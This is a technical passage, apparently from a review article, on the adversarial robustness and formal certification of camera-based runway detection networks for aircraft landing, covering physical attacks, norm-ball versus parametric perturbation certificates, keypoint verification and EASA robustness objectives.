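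In one simulated case, the streaked picture had a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 28.5 decibels compared with the clean one, and the estimated distance rose by 10.4%. That ratio corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 9.6 grey levels. If the ratio was measured over the whole picture, the streak's L2 length is about 20% greater than that of a change of 8 grey levels at every pixel. But the streak is narrow. If it covered 5% of the picture, the root-mean-square change within it would be about 43 grey levels, far outside the usual L-infinity budget.

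An attacker can't adjust a scratch for each frame. He et al. tested scratches on new scenes and vehicles in a similar part of the picture, and the scratches kept between 24% and 92% of their effect.

Runway lamps 3 km away are too faint to cause a visible streak. If a scratch spread 1% of a lamp's light along 100 pixels, each pixel would gain about 0.3 of a grey level at the reference camera's night setting. At 300 m, each would gain about 28 levels. A low sun could produce a streak at any point on the approach. Flare-removal software, general image enhancement and retraining all failed to correct for the scratches, and He and colleagues suggest inspecting the optics instead. For an aircraft, this could be part of ordinary preflight checks.

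Deliberate radio interference acts after the lens, on the electrical signals inside the camera. *Anti-ESIA* (2024) reports lost pixels and coloured strips. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, produced rainbow-like bands that passed through the camera's processing and caused serious errors in object detectors. These striped changes are large. If interference blanked 20 of the reference image's 2,048 rows where they cross the runway, each runway pixel in those rows would fall by 64 grey levels, and the stripe would hide about 15% of the runway's length in the image.

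Tuning interference to a particular frame would be harder still. *Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors* (2021), which covers an older type of sensor, assumes that the attacker can't see the camera's output and therefore can't synchronise the interference with the sensor's readout. Under that assumption, the attacker can't choose a value for each pixel. The threat still matters because ordinary standards for electromagnetic compatibility don't protect against deliberate injection, according to *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2026), and the effects vary with the camera and its surroundings.

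### Control of the video

Someone who has compromised the camera's software, or the link between the camera and the computer, could add any pattern to any frame. Carlini and colleagues advise assuming that an attacker also knows how the network works, since a defence that relies on secrecy fails once the secret is known. With that access and knowledge, the attacker could find the worst image in a norm ball and substitute it for the real frame.

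The same attacker could more simply freeze the picture or shift it. Moving every frame sideways by 100 pixels would displace the threshold by 60 m, which is more than the runway's width. Each frame would still look like a genuine view of a runway, and the network would mark the corners correctly, but the calculated position would be wrong. No certificate for the network could prevent this, because the error isn't in the network. The defences are to authenticate the video, so that the computer rejects altered frames, and to compare the result with a position that doesn't come from the camera.

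A small perturbation might appeal to an attacker who wants recorded video to look normal to investigators afterwards. A shifted picture looks normal too.

### Does the small-norm game match real attackers?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) made this argument more generally in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They looked for a real product or service whose attacker would have to make changes that nobody could distinguish from the original, and found none. Subtle changes help some attackers deny what they did or continue for longer before anyone notices, but if a subtle change fails, they can try a more obvious one.

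Attackers differ in what they are free to change. A spammer can write any message that delivers the advertisement. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally can crop or re-film it, as long as viewers can still follow the fight. Most research on defences instead assumes the attacker is given a randomly chosen picture and can change it only within a norm budget. A norm is also a poor measure of what people notice, because moving a picture by one pixel is barely visible but gives a large norm.

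The best-known example often used to motivate research on small perturbations is an attacker who makes tiny changes to a stop sign to confuse self-driving cars. Knocking the sign over is easier, works every time and requires no knowledge of neural networks. Wind can also knock signs over, so a car has to cope with missing signs anyway. On a landing approach, the equivalent attacks are dazzling the camera or obscuring the runway markings.

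Gilmer and colleagues also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and waits for the network to make an ordinary mistake. A defence that makes the network less accurate on ordinary pictures also makes it more vulnerable to this attack. Boeing's taxiing network steered a simulated aircraft off the runway with nobody attacking it.

Whether a defence is worth its cost in accuracy depends on how often attacks happen. In a comparison that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, one defended network beat the undefended one only if an attacker was present at least 7.1% of the time. The same reasoning works for landings. Suppose a defence raises the rate of missed runways from 0.1% to 0.2% on ordinary approaches and lowers it from 100% to 50% under small-norm attack. With p for the share of approaches under attack, the defence reduces the total number of misses only if:

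0.5 · p > 0.001 · (1 − p)

That requires an attack on more than about one approach in 500, which is implausible for an attack that needs control of the video.

Experiments also support the critique. Gilmer and colleagues tested the leading network for handwritten digits at the time, which was trained to withstand L-infinity changes of 0.3 (about 76 grey levels). They fooled it on every picture by changing only the background pixels, without limit. They also tried drawing a line across the digit at a random angle, and typically needed only six tries to cause an error.

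Carlini and colleagues, who include Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of Gilmer's paper, concede most of this. They call the norm-bounded threat model highly limited and accept that robustness within it doesn't carry over to realistic attacks. But they argue that the well-defined problem is a useful first exercise, because a network that fails under small norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail under realistic ones too.

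The claim is trivially true for an attacker who controls the video, because that attacker can make every change in the ball. For attackers who work through the scene, the ballot results only partly support it. All four classifiers failed on altered files at small budgets and on prints once the budget was large enough. But how badly a classifier did on files was a poor guide to how it did on prints. At 4/255, ResNet-20 got only 40.4% of the files right and CaiT got 98.3%. After printing at 16/255, ResNet-20 got everything right and CaiT fell to 54.0%. An engineer choosing between them for a printed threat would have picked the wrong one from the small-norm results. In Paterson and colleagues' tests with haze, two networks with the same pixel limit likewise differed twofold in the haze they tolerated.

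Carlini and colleagues give another reason to study worst cases, unrelated to attackers. If a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. A deliberate search might find it quickly, and if a strong search finds nothing, that is good evidence against rare accidents. This is a better argument than the one about attackers for aviation, where failure rates this low matter. But the search has to cover the right pictures, and one that stays within 8 grey levels per pixel of a clear-day picture never reaches the same runway in haze.

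### What the certificate guarantees

In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) defend certification. They accept that the norm-bounded threat model is too weak, because real attackers don't keep to a budget, and too strong, because it gives the attacker complete control over the input. But they regard robustness to small-norm perturbations as a minimal requirement for networks in security-critical uses, and as the "bedrock" for other kinds of robustness.

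The bedrock argument is convincing for the tools, because they extend to other kinds of image change. Researchers who certify rotations describe each one by a few parameters and bound those with the same methods. Paterson and colleagues added haze to a verifier that also handles pixel noise. Mangal and colleagues also cite evidence that training for small norms can improve other kinds of robustness. That may hold on average, but Gilmer and colleagues' digit network is a case where it fails completely.

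Mangal and colleagues also argue that nobody can define "looks the same to a person" in general precisely enough to prove anything about it, whereas a norm is exact. This objection is weaker for a landing approach, because the relevant changes can be described physically. Haze, for example, follows Koschmieder's law, which a verifier can use without a theory of human perception.

Their strongest point is that certificates end a long cycle in which researchers publish defences and others break them. A certificate holds against every attack within its budget, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Mangal and colleagues prove that a network's accuracy on a collection of pictures, against any attacker who stays within the budget, is at least the share of pictures that it both labels correctly and has certificates for. The proof assumes that pictures with different correct labels are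 at least twice the budget apart. For the reference runway, this limits the budget to half the runway's contrast with the grass, as before.

The Airbus and ONERA team appears to have certified 35 of 36 boxes at 0.1 of a grey level. Even if the test pictures were a random sample of real approaches, this result would show with 95% confidence only that the method can certify at least about 87% of such pictures.

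A system could also compute a certificate for every frame in flight and give no answer when the check fails. Mangal and colleagues recommend networks with a limited Lipschitz constant for this, because the check is almost instant. Video at 30 frames per second leaves 33 milliseconds per frame, while Marabou's proofs for the taxiing classifier took minutes. An attacker can also make the check fail on purpose, as Mangal and colleagues warn, and on an approach that would mean a go-around.

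A successful proof shows how sensitive the network is near one picture. The runway detector's certificate at 0.05 of a grey level, for example, covers differences in how two computers scale the same stored pixels, since rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic are thousands of times smaller. The L2 distance to the nearest failure also helps to predict errors from sensor noise. But haze at 10 km visibility, a daytime lamp and white paint each change the image by roughly 100 times the detector's largest certified budget or more, so the certificate provides no evidence either way about their effects.

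Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that a certificate can hold for a wrong answer, a general objection that covers the hotel lights at Dublin. A classifier that gives everything the same label would get a certificate for every picture. If an attacker changes the video by 30 grey levels and the network then reports a false runway, a check with a budget of 0.2 will also pass, as long as the false answer is stable within that budget.

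This is consistent with the result of Mangal and colleagues, though the two seem to conflict. They prove that a picture that passes the check in flight can't be an adversarial example, assuming that the attacker stayed within the certified budget. That assumption isn't reasonable for a landing camera, because the only attacker who could stay within the budget has no reason to.

Cullen and colleagues worry that the word "guaranteed" may lead users to drop other protections. They add that attackers who can see the certificates can use them to guide a search for failures. They think only the absence of a certificate is a reliable signal. For the runway detector, even a missing certificate is ambiguous, because it may only mean that the proof method was too loose.

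## What can be certified instead of a norm ball?

Turning the reference camera by 1 degree moves the runway about 87 pixels sideways, more than the runway's width at the threshold. An L-infinity ball would need a radius of at least 40 grey levels to contain the new picture, although the angle alone describes the whole change. No sound certificate for detecting this runway can reach even a radius of 20.

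Researchers can certify a set of pictures defined by such numbers, known as a parametric perturbation. An engineer picks a few physical quantities, such as the camera's angle or the visibility, and gives each a range. The set contains only the pictures that those quantities can produce. With κ (kappa) for the chosen quantities, B for their ranges and G(κ) for the resulting picture, the set is:

{ G(κ) : κ in B }

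A pixel's value usually follows a curve as κ changes, but most verifiers need straight lines. The usual solution is to calculate lower and upper limits for each pixel over the whole range and prove the result for everything in between. Haze and brightness suit this method because they change pixel values gradually. Camera movement is harder because it moves object edges from one pixel to the next.

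### From camera pose to certificate

Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, worked out such limits for a camera that moves or turns. Their method relies on a property of flat surfaces. If a camera photographs a flat surface from two places, a single 3 by 3 matrix, the homography, converts each point's position in one picture into its position in the other:

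H = K · (R − t · nᵀ / d) · K⁻¹

K describes the lens, R the camera's rotation, t its movement, n the direction perpendicular to the surface, and d the camera's distance from the surface. On the reference approach, d is 157 m and the focal length in K is 5,000 pixels. If the camera only rotates, t is zero and the formula no longer depends on the surface, so the result holds for a scene of any shape.

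To find a pixel's value in the new picture, the method works backwards to the place in the old picture that shows the same point. If the camera turns sideways (yaws) by an angle ψ, a pixel x columns from the centre takes its value from column x₀:

x₀ = f · (f sin ψ + x cos ψ) / (f cos ψ − x sin ψ)

Here f is the focal length in pixels. When the reference camera yaws by 1 degree, x₀ is 87.3 columns from a pixel at the centre and 91.1 columns from a pixel 1,000 columns to the side. Earlier verification methods for rotating or stretching a flat image couldn't represent this uneven shift. x₀ usually falls between pixels, so the method blends the values of the four nearest ones.

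As the angle grows, each pixel's value traces a curve. A grass pixel just beside the reference threshold starts at grey level 24. Within about a hundredth of a degree, the runway's edge slides over it and the value climbs to 64. The value stays at 64 until the runway has passed completely, at about 0.87 degrees, and then drops back to 24.

The team samples this curve at several angles and fits straight lines above and below it, using two lines for each limit. A fitted line may still cross the curve between two samples. To rule this out, the team calculates L, the fastest rate at which the gap between line and curve can change. With J(a) and J(b) for the line's overshoot at neighbouring angles a and b, the overshoot between them is at most:

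(J(a) + J(b)) / 2 + L · (b − a) / 2

If this bound is too loose, the program splits the interval and samples again. It then moves the line outwards by the largest overshoot still possible, so the curve is certain to lie inside.

The team passes the finished limits to VENUS, a complete verifier it adapted to accept them. Every limit depends on the same angle, so the proof retains much of the link between pixels that a norm ball discards. The team's benchmark tests allowed a tolerance of 0.01 on the 0 to 1 scale, which can still leave about 2.6 grey levels of slack in each limit. This slack is independent from pixel to pixel, as in a small norm ball, so a network that can't withstand independent changes of that size may fail the proof even if it responds well to real camera movement.

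Wide ranges cause a bigger problem because, over a full degree, straight lines around the grass pixel's curve have to enclose nearly everything between 24 and 64. Dividing the degree into 87 slices, each moving the runway by one pixel, makes the curve almost straight within each slice. Adding a degree of pitch (turning up or down), divided the same way, gives about 7,600 combinations of slices.

The table gives the share of 100 pictures certified for networks from a verification competition.

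| Change in the camera | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 photographs | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, up to 5° | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch, up to 5° | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw, up to 5° | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| Forward, up to 1 m | 50% | 21% | 0% |
| Sideways, up to 1 m | 73% | 83% | 0% |
| Vertical, up to 1 m | 53% | 24% | 0% |

Roll only rotates the picture, and sideways movement only slants it. Training on altered copies often includes these changes, which may explain the higher certified shares. The time limit stopped 178 of the traffic-sign runs, so the zeros don't mean that every sign picture has a real failure. For the digits, the certified share fell from 76% at 1 degree of yaw to zero at 10 degrees.

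Durand and colleagues also tested a network trained on LARD that detects whether a runway is visible, to help a pilot decide whether to continue or go around. They certified 16% of the test pictures for movements of 10 cm and 1% for rotations of 1 degree. At the reference threshold, moving 10 cm sideways shifts the runway by a sixth of a pixel and changes a pixel on its edge by at most 7 grey levels, while a yaw of 1 degree shifts the runway as far as flying 52 m sideways would.

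The 16% is therefore the more worrying result. An aircraft at 250 km/h covers 10 cm in 1.4 milliseconds, and five pictures in six had no certificate for a movement that small. Robust training, which the team did not use, might raise both shares. The team published only the certified shares for this network, so the uncertified pictures may include real failures and pictures for which the limits were too loose.

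A turning camera also brings ground into view that the original picture doesn't show. In the reference image, a yaw of 1 degree uncovers about 91 of the 2,048 columns. The team filled such gaps with black in most tests. On CIFAR-10, with yaw up to 2.5 degrees, it certified 34% of pictures when the gaps were filled with black and 42% when they were filled with a mirror image of the picture's edge. A landing system could avoid the gap by cropping its network input from the middle of a larger picture.

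### Searching for the worst angle

The visibility classifier outputs only yes or no. Theau and Ducoffe tested a pipeline that calculates a position from runway corners located by a YOLOv8-Pose network. On 100 LARD images, they varied the roll by up to 30 degrees either way and multiplied the contrast by factors from 0.4 to 2.5 to find the combination that produced the largest position error.

Most attack algorithms follow a gradient, repeatedly changing the input in whichever direction increases the error. Here this did worse than trying roll angles at random, because the error has many separate peaks as the roll changes and a gradient attack stops at the nearest one. An engineer who runs only a gradient attack could therefore wrongly conclude that a pipeline tolerates roll.

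GeoRobust, a global search, divides the ranges of roll and contrast into rectangles and calculates the error at the centre of each. It then subdivides the rectangles that could contain the largest error, judging by their size and the error at their centre. With roll up to 10 degrees and contrast from 0.7 to 1.4, it raised the median position error above 1,000 m within 2 seconds per picture, while the gradient attack levelled off at about 500 m. In a test with roll alone, the rectangles still under consideration after ten rounds covered less than 20% of the range.

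The search doesn't prove that the other 80% is safe. It assumes that the error can't change faster than some limit, but doesn't establish that limit. The assumption fails if the pipeline switches from one candidate runway to another. The standard version of the algorithm can also return to a rectangle that it skipped in an earlier round. Theau and Ducoffe leave formal verification to future work.

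A proven limit on how fast the error changes with roll would turn such a search into a proof. Suppose the tolerance is 1,000 m and the error never changes by more than 40,000 m per degree of roll. A test with an error of 200 m then proves that the error stays within tolerance for 0.02 degrees on either side. If every test had an error that small, about 750 tests would cover roll from −15 to 15 degrees, and a computer could run them in seconds. Proving the limit is difficult for a network the size of YOLOv8.

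The study's 1,000 m tolerance is loose enough to accept an estimate that puts the reference aircraft 2,100 m from the threshold when it is actually 3,000 m away. A much tighter tolerance would reject many estimates from unaltered pictures, because the pipeline's median error on them was already about 201 m.

The scoring also counts a missed runway as a 5,000 m error. A missed runway normally leads to a go-around, but the system may act on a wrong position, so a requirement should set separate limits for missed runways and position errors.

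### Certificates for keypoints

A verifier can bound where a network places its keypoints, but a landing depends on the position calculated from them. If both corners of the reference threshold appear 2 pixels too far right, and the solver has the aircraft's heading from another sensor, the estimated position moves only 1.2 m sideways. If each corner appears 2 pixels too far outward, the threshold looks 79 pixels wide instead of 75, and the estimated distance falls by about 150 m.

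In *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024), Luo, Wei and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Boeing studied a network that marks 23 points on a parked airliner seen from above. They started from the position and angle errors they would accept and worked backwards to a tolerance for each point, using a linear approximation of the pose solver. When they moved all the points to the edges of their tolerances in random combinations, about 99.9% of the resulting positions were acceptable at their standard setting. The guarantee for the position is therefore statistical, although the proof about the network is formal.

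The input set consists of a photograph, several edited copies and every weighted average of them:

X = α₀X₀ + α₁X₁ + … + αₙXₙ,  with every α at least 0 and all of them adding up to 1

X₀ is the original image. The copies had vehicles, people or other objects pasted in, or had altered brightness or contrast. The largest brightness change was 2 grey levels and the largest contrast change was 1%, both far less than haze at 10 km visibility produces.

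Separate tolerances rule out many permissible errors, because they must be small enough for all 23 points to err in the worst direction at once. Luo and Liu (2026), in *From Decoupled to Coupled*, set one joint tolerance instead. For the runway, such a tolerance could allow both corners to shift together while limiting how far they move apart. Their program searches the range of network outputs calculated by the verifier for any that would violate the joint tolerance. If there are none, the picture is certified.

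The table compares the two methods on the same airliner task, with four edited copies that each add one object to the background. The last column shows how often 100 random pictures from the set all met the tolerance.

| Allowed error in angle and position | Separate tolerances (2024 method) | Joint tolerance (Luo and Liu) | Random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10°; 4, 4 and 20 m | 53.0% | 97.0% | 100% |
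| 5°; 2, 2 and 10 m | 0% | 98.0% | 100% |
| 2°; 0.8, 0.8 and 4 m | 0% | 62.1% | 99.5% |
| 1°; 0.4, 0.4 and 2 m | 0% | 7.2% | 90.7% |

Each row counts only the pictures on which the unperturbed network already met the tolerance. In the last row, 97 of 200 pictures did, so the 7.2% is only seven pictures. With four objects that overlapped the airliner, the joint method certified 51.6% at the loosest tolerance. The method still uses the linear approximation to derive the keypoint tolerance, so its formal guarantee covers the keypoints but not the position.

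A runway has only four corners, so an error in one of them affects the estimated position more than an error in one of 23 points. Tolerances for a runway would probably have to be tighter.

### A runway made of two lines

*NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) makes the most use of the camera's geometry. It models the runway as two white lines on a black background and the camera as an ideal pinhole, and writes this model as a ReLU network with weights set by hand. The network's input describes where the ends of the lines fall in the image. Attaching this network to the one that steers the aircraft gives a single network from the aircraft's state to the steering command, which an ordinary verifier can process.

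Each pixel lights up if a runway line crosses one of its four edges, and checking this takes 68 neurons per pixel for each line. For the 16 by 16 image in the experiment, that is about 17,400 neurons per line. A 128 by 128 crop would need 1.1 million, and the full reference image 285 million.

This approach also covers the aircraft's motion. Santa Cruz and Shoukry divided the possible states into 4,096 small regions, calculated how much the steering could vary within each region without breaking the safety rule, and used a verifier to check the network against that limit. Each region took 76 seconds on average, so checking all of them would take about three and a half days.

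The safety rule only required the aircraft to avoid one unsafe condition, being 800 m from the runway at a height of 200 m with a pitch angle of 57 degrees, so an aircraft could satisfy it and still miss the runway. The check covered 2 seconds of flight in steps of 0.1 seconds, and the model held speed and heading constant.

The model leaves out light, weather and sensor noise. It also leaves out any additional lines in the scene, so it couldn't have revealed the failure in which Boeing's taxiing network mistook a side marking for the centreline. Santa Cruz and Shoukry acknowledge the lack of noise and the difficulty of using more pixels.

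### What the sets leave out

The homography treats everything in view as flat ground. From 157 m up, the roof of a 30 m building beside the reference threshold lines up with ground about 700 m beyond the building. If the aircraft moves 10 m sideways, the roof should shift by 16.7 pixels, but the homography shifts it by 13.5. For a movement of 10 cm, the error is about 0.03 of a pixel. The flat-ground assumption therefore works well for ranges as small as those certified so far, but poorly for tens of metres.

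Certifying a network against each effect separately doesn't certify it against the combination. A network might find the runway's corners after a 5-degree roll in clear air but lose them when haze also cuts the contrast from 40 grey levels to 16. The weighted averages of edited images in the airliner studies don't solve this. If two edited copies each contain one vehicle, the set of averages includes pictures with both vehicles half transparent, but none with both solid.

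Averaging also fails for movement between video frames when the aircraft is turning. At 30 frames per second, an airliner flies 2.3 m per frame, which widens the reference threshold by only 0.06 pixels, so the average of two consecutive frames is close to the true view between them. If the aircraft also turns at 3 degrees per second, the runway moves 8.7 pixels between frames, and the average shows two faint runways. A homography set with 0.1 degree of yaw, the turn between frames, contains the correct views.

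Covering a whole approach takes many such sets. As the aircraft closes from 6,000 to 280 m, the runway threshold grows from 37.5 to about 804 pixels wide, so one set for every pixel of growth makes about 770. Also dividing 10 degrees of yaw into one-pixel slices brings the total to 670,000, before counting pitch, roll or sideways position. Cropping around the runway would remove most of the yaw and pitch from the second network's input. The verifier would then only have to cover the remaining error in the crop's position.

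Every parametric set also depends on the accuracy of its formula, and Ghalan and colleagues dropped the haze formula because networks reacted to it differently than to rendered fog. A partial remedy is to surround every picture in the set with a small norm ball:

{ G(κ) + δ : κ in B, ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε }

An engineer could measure how much real frames differ from the formula's predictions and set ε to cover the difference. This gives small pixel budgets a practical use, but they would have to be larger than they are now. Daylight sensor noise alone can shift a pixel of the 128 by 128 runway crop by about 3 grey levels, roughly 15 times the runway detector's largest certified budget.

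### How to write a physical requirement

A requirement that a verifier can check needs five parts: the physical quantity, its range, the point in the imaging chain where it acts, the error allowed in the output, and the share of cases that must be certified. The table gives examples of the first three on the reference approach.

| Quantity | Range | Effect on the reference image | Where to apply it |
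|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to threshold | 2,960 to 3,000 m | Threshold widens by 1 pixel | Before cropping |
| Roll | 5° either way | Threshold moves 23 pixels sideways | Before cropping |
| Yaw between frames | 0.1° | Runway moves 8.7 pixels | Before cropping |
| Visibility (meteorological optical range) | 10 km to unlimited | Runway pixels brighten by up to 68 grey levels | Light at the sensor |
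| Exposure | 4% either way | Runway pixel at 64 changes by 2.6 grey levels | Sensor reading, before clipping |
| Noise and model error | 3 grey levels either way | Independent change at each pixel | Network input |

The change in pixel values depends on where in the image pipeline the haze is applied. Haze that brightens the runway by 68 grey levels in a linear image brightens it by 53 after the sRGB tone curve, so a requirement that doesn't mention the curve could describe either of two tests.

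The pixel tolerance should follow from the allowed position error. Suppose the landing system is allowed an error of 150 m along the path and 5 m sideways when it is 3 km out. One pixel of threshold width corresponds to 40 m of distance, so the gap between the threshold's corners may change by at most 3.75 pixels. If the heading comes from another sensor, both corners may shift in the same direction by about 8 pixels. A joint tolerance like Luo and Liu's can express both limits. Theau and Ducoffe's pipeline would exceed the 150 m limit on more than half of its unaltered pictures, so its accuracy has to improve before it can be certified.

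A requirement on the share of cases certified has to specify the population. Consecutive frames of one landing are nearly identical, so the sample should consist of separate approaches. If an engineer draws 299 approaches at random and the verifier certifies all of them, that is enough to show with 95% confidence that at least 99% of approaches in the population can be certified. The report should list counterexamples separately from cases that hit the time limit, as Elboher and colleagues did for the taxiing classifier, because counterexamples call for a better network, while timeouts may only call for a better verifier.

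A full requirement for the reference approach might then read: "The calculated position shall be within 150 m of the true position along the path and 5 m sideways, for any combination of distance from 2,960 to 3,000 m, roll up to 5 degrees and visibility of 10 km or more, applied to the light at the sensor. This shall be certified for at least 99% of approaches."

### What regulators ask for

EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024), a concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, sets several robustness objectives, none of which gives a numerical range. Applicants should verify that a trained model stays stable throughout its operational design domain when its input fluctuates, for example because of sensor noise, and that it is robust in adverse conditions, such as snow and fog for computer vision. They therefore have to take the ranges from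 their own definition of the domain.

EASA names physical causes and wants the whole domain covered, whereas most certificates for aircraft networks use pixel norms and cover only the surroundings of a test picture. The agency calls formal methods promising for the robustness objective but says they appear limited to local evaluations. It suggests using them to find inputs that break a network and then adding those inputs to the training data.

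Applicants should repeat the stability and robustness checks on the inference model, which is the trained network after conversion to run on the target computer. If the conversion rounds the weights, a certificate for the trained network may no longer hold, so it is safest to certify the converted model.

EASA describes the paper as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance. The paper covers systems that assist people or work alongside them and leaves advanced automation to a later document. A classifier that advises a pilot on runway visibility fits this scope much more easily than a system that lands without a pilot.

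Two other efforts were meant to supply detail. One is *MLEAP* (2024), a research report that the agency commissioned from outside organisations. In it, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues distinguish image changes at the pixel, domain, object, scene and scenario levels, and suggest linking these levels to the operational design domain. Their test cases were speech recognition for air traffic control, aircraft damage inspection and collision avoidance, so they offer no ranges for a landing camera.

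The other is an industry standard, numbered ED-324 and ARP6983, from a joint working group of the aviation standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE. The group was still writing it when the concept paper appeared, and EASA expected its own research and the standard to supply the accepted ways of meeting its objectives. EASA also planned to revise the guidelines over the following two years, so an applicant should check the current text of both documents before setting any range.

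The 2024 paper is more specific about combined effects. When applicants confirm that their verification is complete, they should show that they evaluated the model's performance across every pair of parameters in the operational design domain. The six quantities in the table above form 15 pairs, which would include roll with haze but not roll, haze and changed exposure together.
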